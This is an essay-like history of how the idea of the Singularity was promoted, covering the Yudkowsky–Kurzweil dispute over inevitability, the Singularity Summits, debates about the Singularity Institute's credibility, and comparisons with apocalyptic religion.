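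In a post to the Extropians list, quoted in *Re: Kasparov and threats to the singularity* (2002), Martin Moore recommended Kurzweil's writing more for the outlook people need to "accept and welcome Change" than for understanding the Singularity. He said the average person had no tools for dealing with such ideas.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Goertzel on 15 June in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He complained mainly that Kurzweil wanted to predict the Singularity and had no interest in influencing it. He wrote that Kurzweil had responded to the idea of influence with "blank incomprehension" whenever the two had talked. Their session titles at Foresight's April gathering, as reported by Angelica, show the same contrast. Kurzweil's was "Brainstorms in Accelerating Change", and Yudkowsky's was "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity".

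In Yudkowsky's view, Kurzweil thought he had won an argument once the audience accepted that the Singularity would happen. Advice on how to improve the chances of a good Singularity implies that things could go badly if nobody follows it, so someone defending inevitability will see the advice as a weak point and argue against it.

Yudkowsky also suggested how Kurzweil had come to think this way. Kurzweil usually argued that engineers could build AI by copying the brain region by region, which was easier to defend than the claim that anyone could understand intelligence in general. Yudkowsky thought a general understanding might produce AI sooner. A speaker could cite the brain as proof that AI is possible and then add that there may be a faster way, but that argument was too complicated for television, so Kurzweil never made it. His thoughts appeared to have "conformed to the worldview" that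 let him win arguments.

Yudkowsky could not observe this, and Kurzweil may have found brain research the more convincing route. But any promoter who gives the same short version for years gets far more practice at defending it than at thinking about what it leaves out. Yudkowsky faced the same danger, since he had advised authors to leave the difficult parts out of introductory articles.

Even so, Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil was "probably a net benefit". People who heard about the Singularity from him might search for the word and find the Institute. Others might come to like the idea of superhuman intelligence as a product of ordinary industry and later make it a personal goal. Yudkowsky considered these benefits accidental and thought a celebrity with money could do much more. He was not ready to congratulate Kurzweil until Kurzweil's next book urged college students to enter relevant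 professions, or Kurzweil gave some money to research on modelling the brain.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that it would be dishonest for him to help spread Kurzweil's version, because he thought it "attractive but untrue". Kurzweil was not being dishonest, since he believed what he wrote.

This follows from his rule that authors must not state what they do not believe, but the rule still left him several honest options. He could have recommended Kurzweil's books with a note on their errors. He could welcome readers who had found the Institute through Kurzweil, and was evidently willing to. He could also have corrected Kurzweil in front of Kurzweil's own readers, but he made his full case on a specialist list that few of them would see.

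Yudkowsky called Kurzweil's version safe, sanitised and comparatively unalarming. The same is true of the introductory articles Yudkowsky had recommended in the Plan. The important difference is what readers have to give up when they learn more. An introductory article can be vague about superhuman minds and still tell readers that the outcome depends on what people do. Someone who had learned from Kurzweil that progress would take care of everything would have to abandon the main point of what they had learned.

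### Checking the charge against Kurzweil's words

Earlier that week, in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) had answered questions from an online audience that included Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. (Kurzweil had said the mid-2040s.) Kurzweil replied that machines able to pass the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as a person, would not transform history at once, because they would still have to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. In his post, Yudkowsky called the two dates "bizarre" and did not mention this answer.

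Yudkowsky had a point all the same, and Kurzweil's equations show why. In his exchange with More, Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Each then feeds the other, and both grow exponentially. Once he added rising spending on computers, the rate of growth itself increased. On that basis he made four projections:

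| Year | Computing power | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One human brain | $1,000 |
| 2037 | One human brain | One cent |
| 2049 | All human brains together | $1,000 |
| 2059 | All human brains together | One cent |

Computing becomes 100,000 times cheaper from each row to the next. The three steps take 14, 12 and 10 years, so progress speeds up gradually, with no sudden jump around 2029, when machines are supposed to overtake the people designing them. At the April gathering, Yudkowsky had asked why AIs thinking a million times faster than humans would not speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil answered that this was "another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course".

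But Kurzweil knew that a small change in the assumptions would give a very different result. If computing power grows with the square of knowledge, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. He had discussed this with Hans Moravec, and found that letting spending on computers grow along with knowledge gave the same result. He found this version difficult to imagine, so he assumed that growth would stop just short of infinity. He chose the smooth version, which he called "conservative" and which was also easier to defend. Neither version has a term for human decisions.

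Kurzweil's statements about inevitability mostly support Yudkowsky too, because they imply that one volunteer could not change the pace of technological progress. He told More that stopping this progress was "essentially impossible" and that two world wars had not slowed it at all. In the chat, he said it would take a "total disaster" to stop the process, which was possible but unlikely.

A programmer in the audience asked how to help. Kurzweil replied that the Singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and that there was no single project to join. This is only weak evidence that he thought people couldn't influence how the Singularity began, because Vinge, who thought they could, also listed fields without naming a project. The two men differed more clearly when Yudkowsky asked what they would say to the first team about to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil doubted that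 there would be such a clear threshold and suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge said it was hard to think of surefire safety advice, but he bet that arms races against the clock were most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

Yudkowsky exaggerated in other places. Kurzweil did not claim that copying the brain was the only route to AI. He listed software techniques among the advances that mattered, and he thought strong AI might come before the nanotechnology needed to study the brain in full detail. He also called an unstoppable engineered pathogen a "grave danger" and said people would need antiviral technologies "in time". Somebody has to develop those technologies before the pathogen appears, so he did leave room for action.

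Kurzweil left much less room for influencing what an AI would want. The host asked why such superior minds would bother to serve humans. Vinge quoted an answer Yudkowsky had given at a Foresight meeting a few years earlier, that people had originally designed them to like us. Kurzweil's answer, which gave designers no role, was that "for a while anyway" they would want to preserve human knowledge, as people value things from their own past.

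John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had criticised Kurzweil in March for a different kind of passivity. In *THE REALITY CLUB* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), a page of responses to Kurzweil's essay on the Singularity, he wrote that he was disappointed to see "cheerleading predictions" from someone who was not working on the technical problems. This was a little harsh, since Kurzweil had built his career on pattern recognition, a part of AI. McCarthy thought human-level AI needed fundamental new concepts, which might take five years or 500.

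Believing that an outcome is inevitable need not stop people from working toward it. A country's harvest is fairly predictable, but only because farmers sow every year, which they do because it pays. Companies likewise have commercial reasons to improve computers, whatever their engineers believe about the Singularity. But research on making a future superintelligence safe had no customers in 2002 and depended on a few donors and volunteers who thought their help would make a difference. Kurzweil's framing was therefore most likely to discourage the work Yudkowsky thought most important.

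### More's passive believers

Max More raised a similar problem before Yudkowsky did, but he worried more about the audience than the speaker. He feared that if hopes of salvation took over the idea, otherwise rational people would become what he called "Passive Singularitarians" and conclude that they no longer had any responsibility for the future.

He thought he could already see the pattern among people who hoped to live for centuries. A distressing number of them apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. The belief might shorten their lives even if it was true, since they had to survive until the cure arrived. More thought passive belief would do good only if it replaced much less reasonable beliefs. He was also uneasy about some of Vinge's language, such as his description of the Singularity as "a throwing away of all the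 previous rules".

Kurzweil replied that he shared More's antipathy to passivity. If technology was a "double-edged sword", he said, it could go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity, so people needed to keep their eye on "the ethical ball". Yudkowsky later wrote that Kurzweil would argue against any suggestion that the Singularity could go wrong unless people acted, but here Kurzweil suggested this himself. However, he also suggested that humans might have an inclination towards salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". More asked who could have given them this inclination, since he saw no evidence that anyone had designed humans. Telling believers that their longing for salvation was always about the Singularity also risks encouraging the passivity that Kurzweil said he disliked.

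More also thought progress should be called highly likely rather than inevitable. He found Kurzweil's trends compelling, but the history of such arguments since the Enlightenment had made him wary, especially when they came with a date. He expected human habits to slow progress. In his work with businesses, he had seen companies buy powerful software and fail to benefit because they did not reorganise around it. Even if progress was almost certain overall, he argued, it could fail in particular places, and patients could die because religious conservatives had held up stem-cell research. The date also affected personal plans, since someone who expects the human era to last another 50 years has more reason to save money than someone who expects 25.

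Kurzweil and Yudkowsky nevertheless meant different things by avoiding passivity. By 2005, Kurzweil was defining a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. He was active about his own health, taking large numbers of supplements in the hope of living to see the Singularity. But a person could meet his definition without doing anything for anyone else, whereas Yudkowsky had required a Singularitarian to work towards the Singularity.

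### Correcting a friendly mistake

Yudkowsky's estimate of a net benefit depended on people moving on from Kurzweil to accounts he considered more accurate. But someone who believes that helpful machines will arrive on schedule has little reason to look further, so a reassuring mistake can last even when it would be easy to correct.

The popular version also put some people off. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, on LessWrong, said Kurzweil deserved applause for bringing transhumanist ideas into mainstream culture, but one commenter doubted that his overall effect was positive. Kurzweil's writings and public persona were among the main reasons this commenter did not take the Singularity seriously for a long time, until the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky had written, presented it more sensibly. Another commenter had come across the Singularity in something like Wikipedia's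 list of pseudosciences, seen Kurzweil's quotations and exponential graphs, and dismissed it, despite already believing that people could build AI and that it would have a profound effect.

These are only two cases, and both people were eventually persuaded. Anyone Kurzweil put off for good would be unlikely to comment on LessWrong, and anyone he won over might see no reason to mention it.

The same discussion shows how a doubtful claim can damage trust in better ones. Kurzweil had predicted that solar power would meet the world's energy needs within about 20 years, because total solar output was doubling every two years. A commenter objected that he had switched from the falling cost of panels to the growth in total output, and had ignored the cost of land and installation. The commenter was bothered less by the forecast than by the reasoning, which cast doubt on Kurzweil's other conclusions.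 Another participant supplied decades of price data that made cheap solar power look more plausible. After a long technical exchange unrelated to superintelligence, the critic became "a little more hopeful" about solar power.

By 2009, the Institute faced such doubts itself. The science blog Weird Things (2009) had attacked futurists who charged for lectures promising radical life extension within decades, citing the Institute's own Singularity Summit as an example. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, replied that many of the criticisms of Kurzweil were valid but that the blogger had missed a few crucial points. Vassar was thus trying to separate the Institute's case from that of Kurzweil, its most famous ally.

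Outsiders did not always see the difference. In *Ray Kurzweil's 'Law of Accelerating Returns'*, a forum user who had just met Vassar, the Institute's president, described Kurzweil as its director, recommended one of Kurzweil's essays and reported "starting to become a true believer". This is roughly the benefit Yudkowsky had predicted, except that the new enthusiast was still recommending Kurzweil after meeting Vassar.

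Yudkowsky was already trying to correct the word's meaning in July 2001, before the dispute, when he complained that people were confusing Vinge's idea with a mathematical curve that showed world population reaching infinity in 2029. He later settled for describing accelerating change as one of three schools of thought about the Singularity. Kurzweil's version remained the familiar one. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still introduces the Singularity with Kurzweil's forecast that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines.

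Yudkowsky was also partly wrong about what needed correcting. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are large neural networks trained with enormous computing power. Their builders did not copy the brain region by region, as Kurzweil expected, but they did not begin with a general understanding of intelligence either. Although the Institute's pages gave readers in 2002 a stronger reason to act than Kurzweil did, his date of 2029 for human-level AI has aged much better than the Plan's target of 2010.

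## Credibility, conferences and the fear of looking like a cult

Few people who heard about the Singularity from Kurzweil or the Institute could check the technical arguments, so most had to judge a strange claim largely by who made it and what else that person believed.

This is often a reasonable way to judge. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable. The speaker then says something that 1% of reliable speakers would say, but 10% of unreliable ones. The listener should lower the chance that the speaker is reliable to about 9%, and give less weight to everything else the speaker says, including the parts that are true.

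Careful wording was therefore not enough for promoters of the Singularity. An article that followed all of Yudkowsky's advice on future shock could still fail because readers knew nothing about its author, or knew something odd. The Institute's most visible response was to present its ideas on the same stage as people the public already respected.

### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians, introduced the speakers by their achievements. Douglas Hofstadter had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Sebastian Thrun's team had won $2 million in a race for driverless cars, and Peter Thiel had founded PayPal.

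Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the summit's official host, and the Institute was one of six co-sponsors. When Fight Aging! called the Institute the main driving force behind the event, the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate and that it was a Stanford event. A claim about superintelligence would have sounded more respectable coming from Stanford. Yet *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's own page about the conferences, lists the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. Fight Aging! also praised the Institute's progress from a personal venture to a professional advocacy group, and wrote that Thiel's support would give it great cachet "in monied circles".

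The first programme was fairly balanced. The environmental writer Bill McKibben spoke on "Being good enough", and the novelist Cory Doctorow on "Singularity or Dark Age?". But three days before the event, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes, the sociologist who had written about the Extropians, and Hughes spoke at the second Summit in 2007.

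The Summit became larger and more expensive. MIRI says it had about 25 "eminent speakers" a year and audiences of more than 800. For the New York Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) promised leading authorities on subjects including venture capital, forecasting, consciousness and longer life.

Hanson, one of the invited speakers, objected before the event in *Singularity PR Dupes?*. People were paying $500 each to attend what the organisers called the world's leading dialogue on the Singularity. He listed eight controversial claims associated with the word, including that smarter-than-human machines were likely within a few decades, that a single machine or small group would probably take over everything, and that the future therefore depended on giving such machines stable values. Many of the speakers were distinguished, but he expected only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Institute's Anna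 Salamon to address the main disputes directly, and all three to argue in favour. He expected to be the only sceptic, but he doubted only some of the claims and his talk would barely touch on them.

He suspected that the organisers hoped to gain credibility for their claims by having credible people speak at the same event about something else. He asked how common this strategy was, how well it worked, whether it was fair, and how much agreeing to speak made a person seem to share the event's views.

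Hanson took the subject seriously and expected smarter-than-human machines within roughly 50 to 200 years, probably after an era of "emulations", human brains copied into computers. He thought it extremely unlikely that one project would take over the world and then lose control of its own values, because that would go against most experience of innovation. He and Yudkowsky had debated these questions the year before, so the Summit could have hosted an informed debate.

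One reader replied that Hanson, who often wrote about how people signal their status, ought to applaud the organisers' skill at it. The reader argued that they were raising the status of futurism, a public good that would bring money and attention to the whole field and benefit Hanson's own career. Another person, apparently one of the organisers, replied that agreeing to speak implied almost no endorsement of the claims, but strongly implied that the organisers had enough standing to invite people of that rank. This person also thought association with high-status people was necessary, though not sufficient, to make an issue mainstream.

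These replies concede most of what Hanson suspected and defend it as useful. The defence is partly right, since somebody has to make an unfashionable subject respectable before universities will study it. But status attaches to the whole subject, so it helps Kurzweil's predicted dates and Yudkowsky's fears equally, whichever of them is right. A neuroscientist's talk on neuroscience is not evidence for any of Hanson's eight claims. If people in the audience thought it was, the organisers gained from a misunderstanding. Under Yudkowsky's own rule of honesty, the test is whether such people would feel misled once they learned what the neuroscientist really thought.

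MIRI lists the title of every talk and panel, which allows a rough check. The table shows how many titles mention a singularity or an intelligence explosion, not counting mentions of the conference's name.

| Summit | Talks and panels listed | Titles naming a singularity or intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15 | 6 |
| 2007 | 25 | 6 |
| 2008 | 15 | 3 |
| 2009 | 31 | 6 |
| 2010 | 21 | 0 |
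| 2011 | 24 | 1 |
| 2012 | 17 | 1 |

Hanson was right about the 2009 programme as a whole, but a little too severe. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke on "Simulation and the singularity", Thiel related the subject to macroeconomics, and several other talks covered routes to human-level AI. However, the journal The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the second day opened with short talks on topics "pretty peripheral to the Singularity", and its correspondent skipped the first few.

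His objection fits the later Summits even better. About a quarter of the talk titles named the subject in the first four years, but only 2 of 62 did in the last three. Titles are a crude measure, and counting them this way misses Yudkowsky's 2011 talk on open problems in Friendly AI. But the 2012 speakers included Steven Pinker on the history of violence and the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses, and neither title suggests a view on superintelligence.

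Popular accounts did include lists of respected names. A passage in *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, a post about the conservative American broadcaster, states that Kurzweil is not alone in expecting an intelligence explosion this century. It names Justin Rattner of Intel, the physicist Michael Nielsen, the AI researcher Richard Sutton and Chalmers. Three of the four had spoken at Summits, but the passage gives their own forecasts, such as Chalmers's 50% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2100. These forecasts are better support than Summit attendance because they show which claim each person accepts.

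### The 2010 argument about outlandish claims

The Summits could raise the Institute's standing, but its staff could also damage that standing by what they said elsewhere. A graduate student in pure mathematics, writing as multifoliaterose, argued this in August 2010 in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion site that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays. Multifoliaterose agreed that more people should think seriously about risks to humanity's survival, and wished that the many clever people they had met in graduate school would do so, but most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

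The main example was Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He said that Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Another colleague would have the task of recognising a second Yudkowsky if one appeared, but "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that". Listeners could easily take this as a claim that his work was worth more than almost anyone else's. The author said that nobody had the information to verify such a claim and that people are very quick to suspect a bid for status, but did not call the claim false.

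The post then made a stronger accusation, that by talking like this Yudkowsky had increased the risk of human extinction. He could have done so only if listeners' distrust spread from him to the subject itself. A listener who merely decided that he was unreliable should ignore his warning and go back to their earlier opinion.

The author suggested two ways this could happen. People keep something like a running approval score for each idea, so a bad impression of Yudkowsky lowers the score for the cause he supports. Others then avoid the cause because they do not want colleagues to associate them with it. A third possibility requires no irrationality. If the best-known advocates of an idea seem unreliable, a busy person may reasonably infer that the case for it is weak, since a strong case would have attracted better advocates.

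The author believed that donations to the Institute were doing net harm. Carl Shulman, who later joined its research staff, thought its overall effect on the idea was positive. The author argued that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be careful about making claims people would not believe.

Some replies defended candour. One commenter used to wince when Yudkowsky faced an awkward question in a recorded debate, expecting him either to sound mad or to back away from his views. Instead he answered directly and sounded reasonable. The commenter thought that audiences see through insincerity, so hiding unpopular beliefs would damage trust in the Institute more than the beliefs did. Another had first read Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and was impressed enough to consider his stranger claims. In the earlier arithmetic,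 this reader would have started with a much higher estimate of his reliability. The author knew of such people but thought that, on average, the outlandish claims drove people away.

Candour and caution conflict less than these replies suggest. The author was not asking anyone to lie, and a person can honestly decline to estimate how important they are to the planet.

Another participant preferred a few really good allies to many mediocre ones who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing. They cared more about the top 5% of an audience than the average, but also wanted ideas to spread fast, because that would enlarge the population that the 5% came from. The Plan had applied similar reasoning to its first stage. A newcomer to the site applied the argument to fundraising, saying that a charity can raise more money by dividing opinion, because people who think it is mad give no less than people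 who have never heard of it.

The argument works if the people put off by provocative remarks cannot do any damage. But as another commenter pointed out, funding agencies, technology companies, politicians, military planners and students choosing a career might all matter eventually. Suppose a remark reaches 1,000 researchers, wins three dedicated supporters and makes 200 others avoid the topic. If some of the 200 sit on grant committees or supervise doctoral students, the harm could outweigh the gain. The argument also depends on the most able people being the ones who can overlook an odd manner. The post's author had found that very intelligent people were often not especially open-minded, and thought they could still do useful research. The author understood Vassar to hold that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, but invited him to correct this.

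Another commenter thought the problem was more than public relations. People who study epidemics have to get through peer review and win government grants, so their ideas face rigorous criticism before the public hears of them. In the commenter's view, the Institute had a poor image because it was too far removed from professional science to face the same demands.

The discussion soon turned to whether LessWrong looked like a cult. Yudkowsky had recently deleted a post by a member called Roko, who then left. A relative newcomer who shared the site's concern about technological risks wrote that a stranger reading about this could only conclude that there was "some loony cult thing going on". Another participant doubted that most people at that month's Summit had heard of the deletion. That participant was probably right, but the attempt to suppress the post later became one of the best-known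 stories about the site.

Two commenters then worked through published checklists for identifying cults and reached opposite conclusions. One counted LessWrong's long canon of essays, its certainty about religion and its leader's sense of a special mission, and thought it was a likely cult by the lists' criteria. The other found that between two and four of the six items on one list applied, only one of them strongly, and called it "probably not a cult". These checklists are too loose to settle much. Members could hold this argument in public on their leader's own site, which is better evidence that he was not beyond criticism. But a movement has already lost some of its audience when its supporters have to check whether it is a cult.

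In February 2014, the author added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The author still considered the post's concerns legitimate, but less important than they had first thought, and wrote that the Institute had changed so much that the criticisms no longer applied. The note withdraws the post's verdict on the Institute but not the reasoning about credibility.

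### GiveWell asks for evidence

A much more detailed assessment appeared in May 2012. Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to consider the Institute, but in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. Some of his reasons were technical, such as his view that the Institute had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, offering answers as mapping software does, rather than as an agent that acts on its own goals. He also examined how well the Institute had made its case.

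He had read a very large share of the organisation's published arguments and had never seen a clear response to his main objections. Because the organisation aimed to raise awareness of AI risk, he counted this as evidence against its general competence. He also thought that if it had argued such enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements.

The Institute's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil, two of the Summit's founders. He could find no statement from either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and after watching them at Summits he thought they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to regard safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the Institute because of the Summit or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. His doubt about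 the two men was similar to Hanson's earlier question about whether the conference's guests agreed with its theme.

The Institute's apparent belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational also troubled him. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that their author can play. Better evidence would be a successful business, a major prize or some other achievement that outsiders could recognise. He feared that when people rejected the Institute's arguments, it tended to blame their poor reasoning instead of improving its own. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, also bothered him.

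Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving it, but he called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising cause and planned to investigate it further. He had a low opinion of the idea's best-known advocates but did not hold it against the idea, contrary to the worry in the 2010 post. However, he was an unusually patient reader and had spent a long time talking to the Institute's supporters.

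Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director since late 2011, had seen a draft of Holden Karnofsky's critique and told him that most of his complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. In his July *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser repeated that the Institute's arguments were often vague and agreed that it generally lacked impressive endorsements. As far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook now gave three and a half pages to AI risk and Friendly AI. He also admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, but argued that rationality is only a weak predictor of success in life.

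Karnofsky had asked why the Institute, which was meant to work on the theory of safe AI, spent most of its time on other things. Muehlhauser answered that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough interested people to find exceptional mathematicians among them. The Institute had neither, so it had mostly built a movement, through LessWrong, the Summits and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He thought the essays and the fan fiction had probably raised more awareness than a set of precise academic papers would have.

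This may be true of awareness, but papers also serve to establish credibility. In an earlier talk, *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser explained that he had once urged the Institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly because it would look more credible. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. He said that more people read blog posts, and that journals took between four months and two years to publish an article and required dozens of hours of revision. He thought the time was better spent on new ideas, and estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting to be written up. But anyone can publish a blog post, and the demands of peer review are part of what makes a journal article persuasive. An outsider who cannot judge the argument can at least see that it has survived hostile reviewers.

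Muehlhauser saw a division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group. That group had Oxford's name and published many peer-reviewed papers, while the Singularity Institute could do stranger and more flexible things. He acknowledged that his organisation had "concentrated some bad reputation" that a new one would not have, but thought reforming it would be easier than starting again.

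The Institute made considerable reforms. It won court judgments against the two former employees responsible for the theft and tightened its financial controls. It began to seek endorsements, wrote clearer summaries of its arguments, and helped launch a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach clear thinking. Within a year of Karnofsky's post it had also dropped the word "Singularity". Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and in 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which he then led, gave the renamed organisation $500,000.

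### The comparison with religion

Muehlhauser listed another handicap that reform could not remove: the Institute's mission "pattern-matches to science fiction and apocalyptic religion". Max More had worried in 2002 that hopes of salvation would take over the idea of the Singularity, and some scholars thought those hopes had been part of it from the start.

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, made the fullest comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which sets the books of Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon destroy evil and give the saved glorious new bodies in an eternal kingdom. In the modern books, people suffer because their bodies are slow, forgetful and mortal, but evolution will soon produce transcendent machines,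 and human minds will live forever as software. Both the ancient and modern writers treat the change as certain and expect the dead to return, although Moravec and Kurzweil would bring them back as detailed simulations.

Geraci thought these themes gave the books cultural authority and helped explain their success. He found references to the Singularity in *Rolling Stone*, in a congressional report on nanotechnology and in a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, where most contributors were sceptical. More than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 graduate places at Singularity University, a training programme that Kurzweil helped found on a NASA campus with money from Google. In Geraci's survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this type, though he recruited them largely through robotics websites.

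This shows that the ideas were popular and resembled religious ones, but not that the resemblance made them popular. They may also have spread because Kurzweil was a successful inventor and a fluent speaker, and because his predictions were hopeful. Geraci's best evidence for a religious influence comes from Japan, where books about robots draw on Shinto and Buddhist ideas, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The comparison suggests that local religion affects how people imagine machines.

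If Geraci is right, the religious pattern helped promote the Singularity to a general audience that already knew similar stories. But it put off scientists who noticed the resemblance, and the Institute needed scientists more than it needed a general audience.

Dale Carrico, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, was much more hostile. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) called the belief that technology will become god-like, or make people so, "fundamentally undemocratic". He developed the comparison in a later journal article, *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), which argued that futurists inflate ordinary problems until they match the traditional attributes of God. Network security and usable software become superintelligence (omniscience), medical research becomes the conquest of ageing and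 death (omnipotence), and public welfare becomes limitless abundance (perfect benevolence). In his account, membership organisations then gather around gurus who have little standing elsewhere.

Carrico's political point holds even without the theology. If a machine is going to abolish scarcity, nobody has to argue about who pays for hospitals, and he thought talk of inevitable progress hid the fact that people with different interests have to fight over such things. His dismissal of AI has aged badly. He wrote that AI's champions had always been wrong to expect it soon, and that rising computer power was no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses. Much of the progress in AI since then has depended on rising computer power.

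Michael Anissimov, the Institute's former advocacy director, acknowledged the ambitions. In a passage quoted in Carrico (2009), in *achievement of superlative futurology*, he called "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance" a perfect summary of "what we want and need". Carrico answered that these were not the sort of thing anyone could achieve. Anissimov's candour may have appealed to people who already shared his hopes, but it also gave Carrico a quotation endorsing the aims he was attacking.

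Most defenders replied that the idea's resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether it is true. One pointed out that people take antibiotics and homeopathic remedies for the same reasons, but only antibiotics work. Likewise, people's hope of living longer is not evidence for or against a given technology being possible. Another thought people should ask whether the Singularity is plausible and what would follow from it, not whether it resembles a religion.

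They are right that an analogy cannot refute a technical argument, but their answer does not address Geraci's point. He was explaining why the ideas spread and how they influenced policy, which he held mattered whether or not the ideas were plausible. His explanation does weaken one kind of support for the Singularity, because if people find a story attractive for its shape, the number who believe it is little evidence that it is true. The long record of failed apocalyptic predictions is also a fair reason to demand strong evidence for a new one, though not to refuse to consider it.

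The comparison also fits some believers much better than others. One Facebook group asked its members to send "Singularity messages" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month, in honour of the year 2045. Yudkowsky, by contrast, denied that a good outcome was certain and by then expected disaster unless people solved a difficult technical problem. Taillandier's (2021) reading in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* allows for such differences. She studies mainly American sources since the 1960s and finds three separate pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She connects them to different liberal ideas about how people make history, rather than to a shared theology.

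### Warnings from better-known people

In the 2020s, people with much stronger credentials began giving the warning. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Summit speakers had lent the Institute their names while talking about other subjects, but these signatories endorsed the disputed claim itself. Karnofsky had asked for such an endorsement in 2012, although the 2023 statement did not mention Friendly AI or support any particular organisation.

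Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, sought outside support for their more extreme position when they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Ben Bernanke, the economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book as a clear and compelling account of the risks that advanced AI could pose. His endorsement is far more impressive than anything the Institute could show Karnofsky, but it makes a much weaker claim than the book's title. A reader who takes it as agreement that everyone will die is making the mistake Hanson warned about.

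Eminent speakers can also have interests of their own. When the head of an AI company calls the technology dangerously powerful, a sceptic may take the warning as advertising. Hinton was less exposed to this suspicion because he left Google in 2023 and said he had done so to speak freely about the dangers.

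## Whether spreading the idea helped bring the danger closer

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement warning about the kind of machine they were competing to build. One of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky helped both DeepMind and OpenAI get started. The Singularity's promoters told people that superhuman AI was possible, important and dangerous, and may have persuaded some of them to try to build it.

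### Predictions that change what happens

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Predictions can also defeat themselves. If forecasters warn of heavy holiday traffic and enough drivers stay at home, the roads stay clear. In both cases, belief in the prediction changes the probability of the event.

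A warning about AI combines the prediction that people will be able to build superhuman AI, perhaps quite soon, with the prediction that it will probably end badly unless its builders take great care. The first could attract investors and engineers who help make it come true, while the second could attract people whose work on safety makes a bad outcome less likely.

Promoting the idea could make superhuman AI both more likely to be built soon and less likely to cause a catastrophe, so the net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose that without promotion there is a 40% chance that someone builds superhuman AI by a given date, and a 30% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The overall risk from AI built by that date is 12%. If promotion raises the first figure to 60%, it has to cut the second to 20% to keep the overall risk at 12%. If it cuts the second only to 25%, the overall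 risk rises to 15%, even though any AI that people build is safer.

Sociologists have studied how shared expectations steer money and talent. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. Once engineers announce that something is possible and funders put it on their agendas, the engineers have to deliver it and rival firms feel they must pursue it too. He cited the worldwide race for high-definition television as one example. Nik Brown and Mike Michael found in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product has proved useful, when investors have little else to go on. They also found that failed expectations had severely damaged the credibility of some professions and industries.

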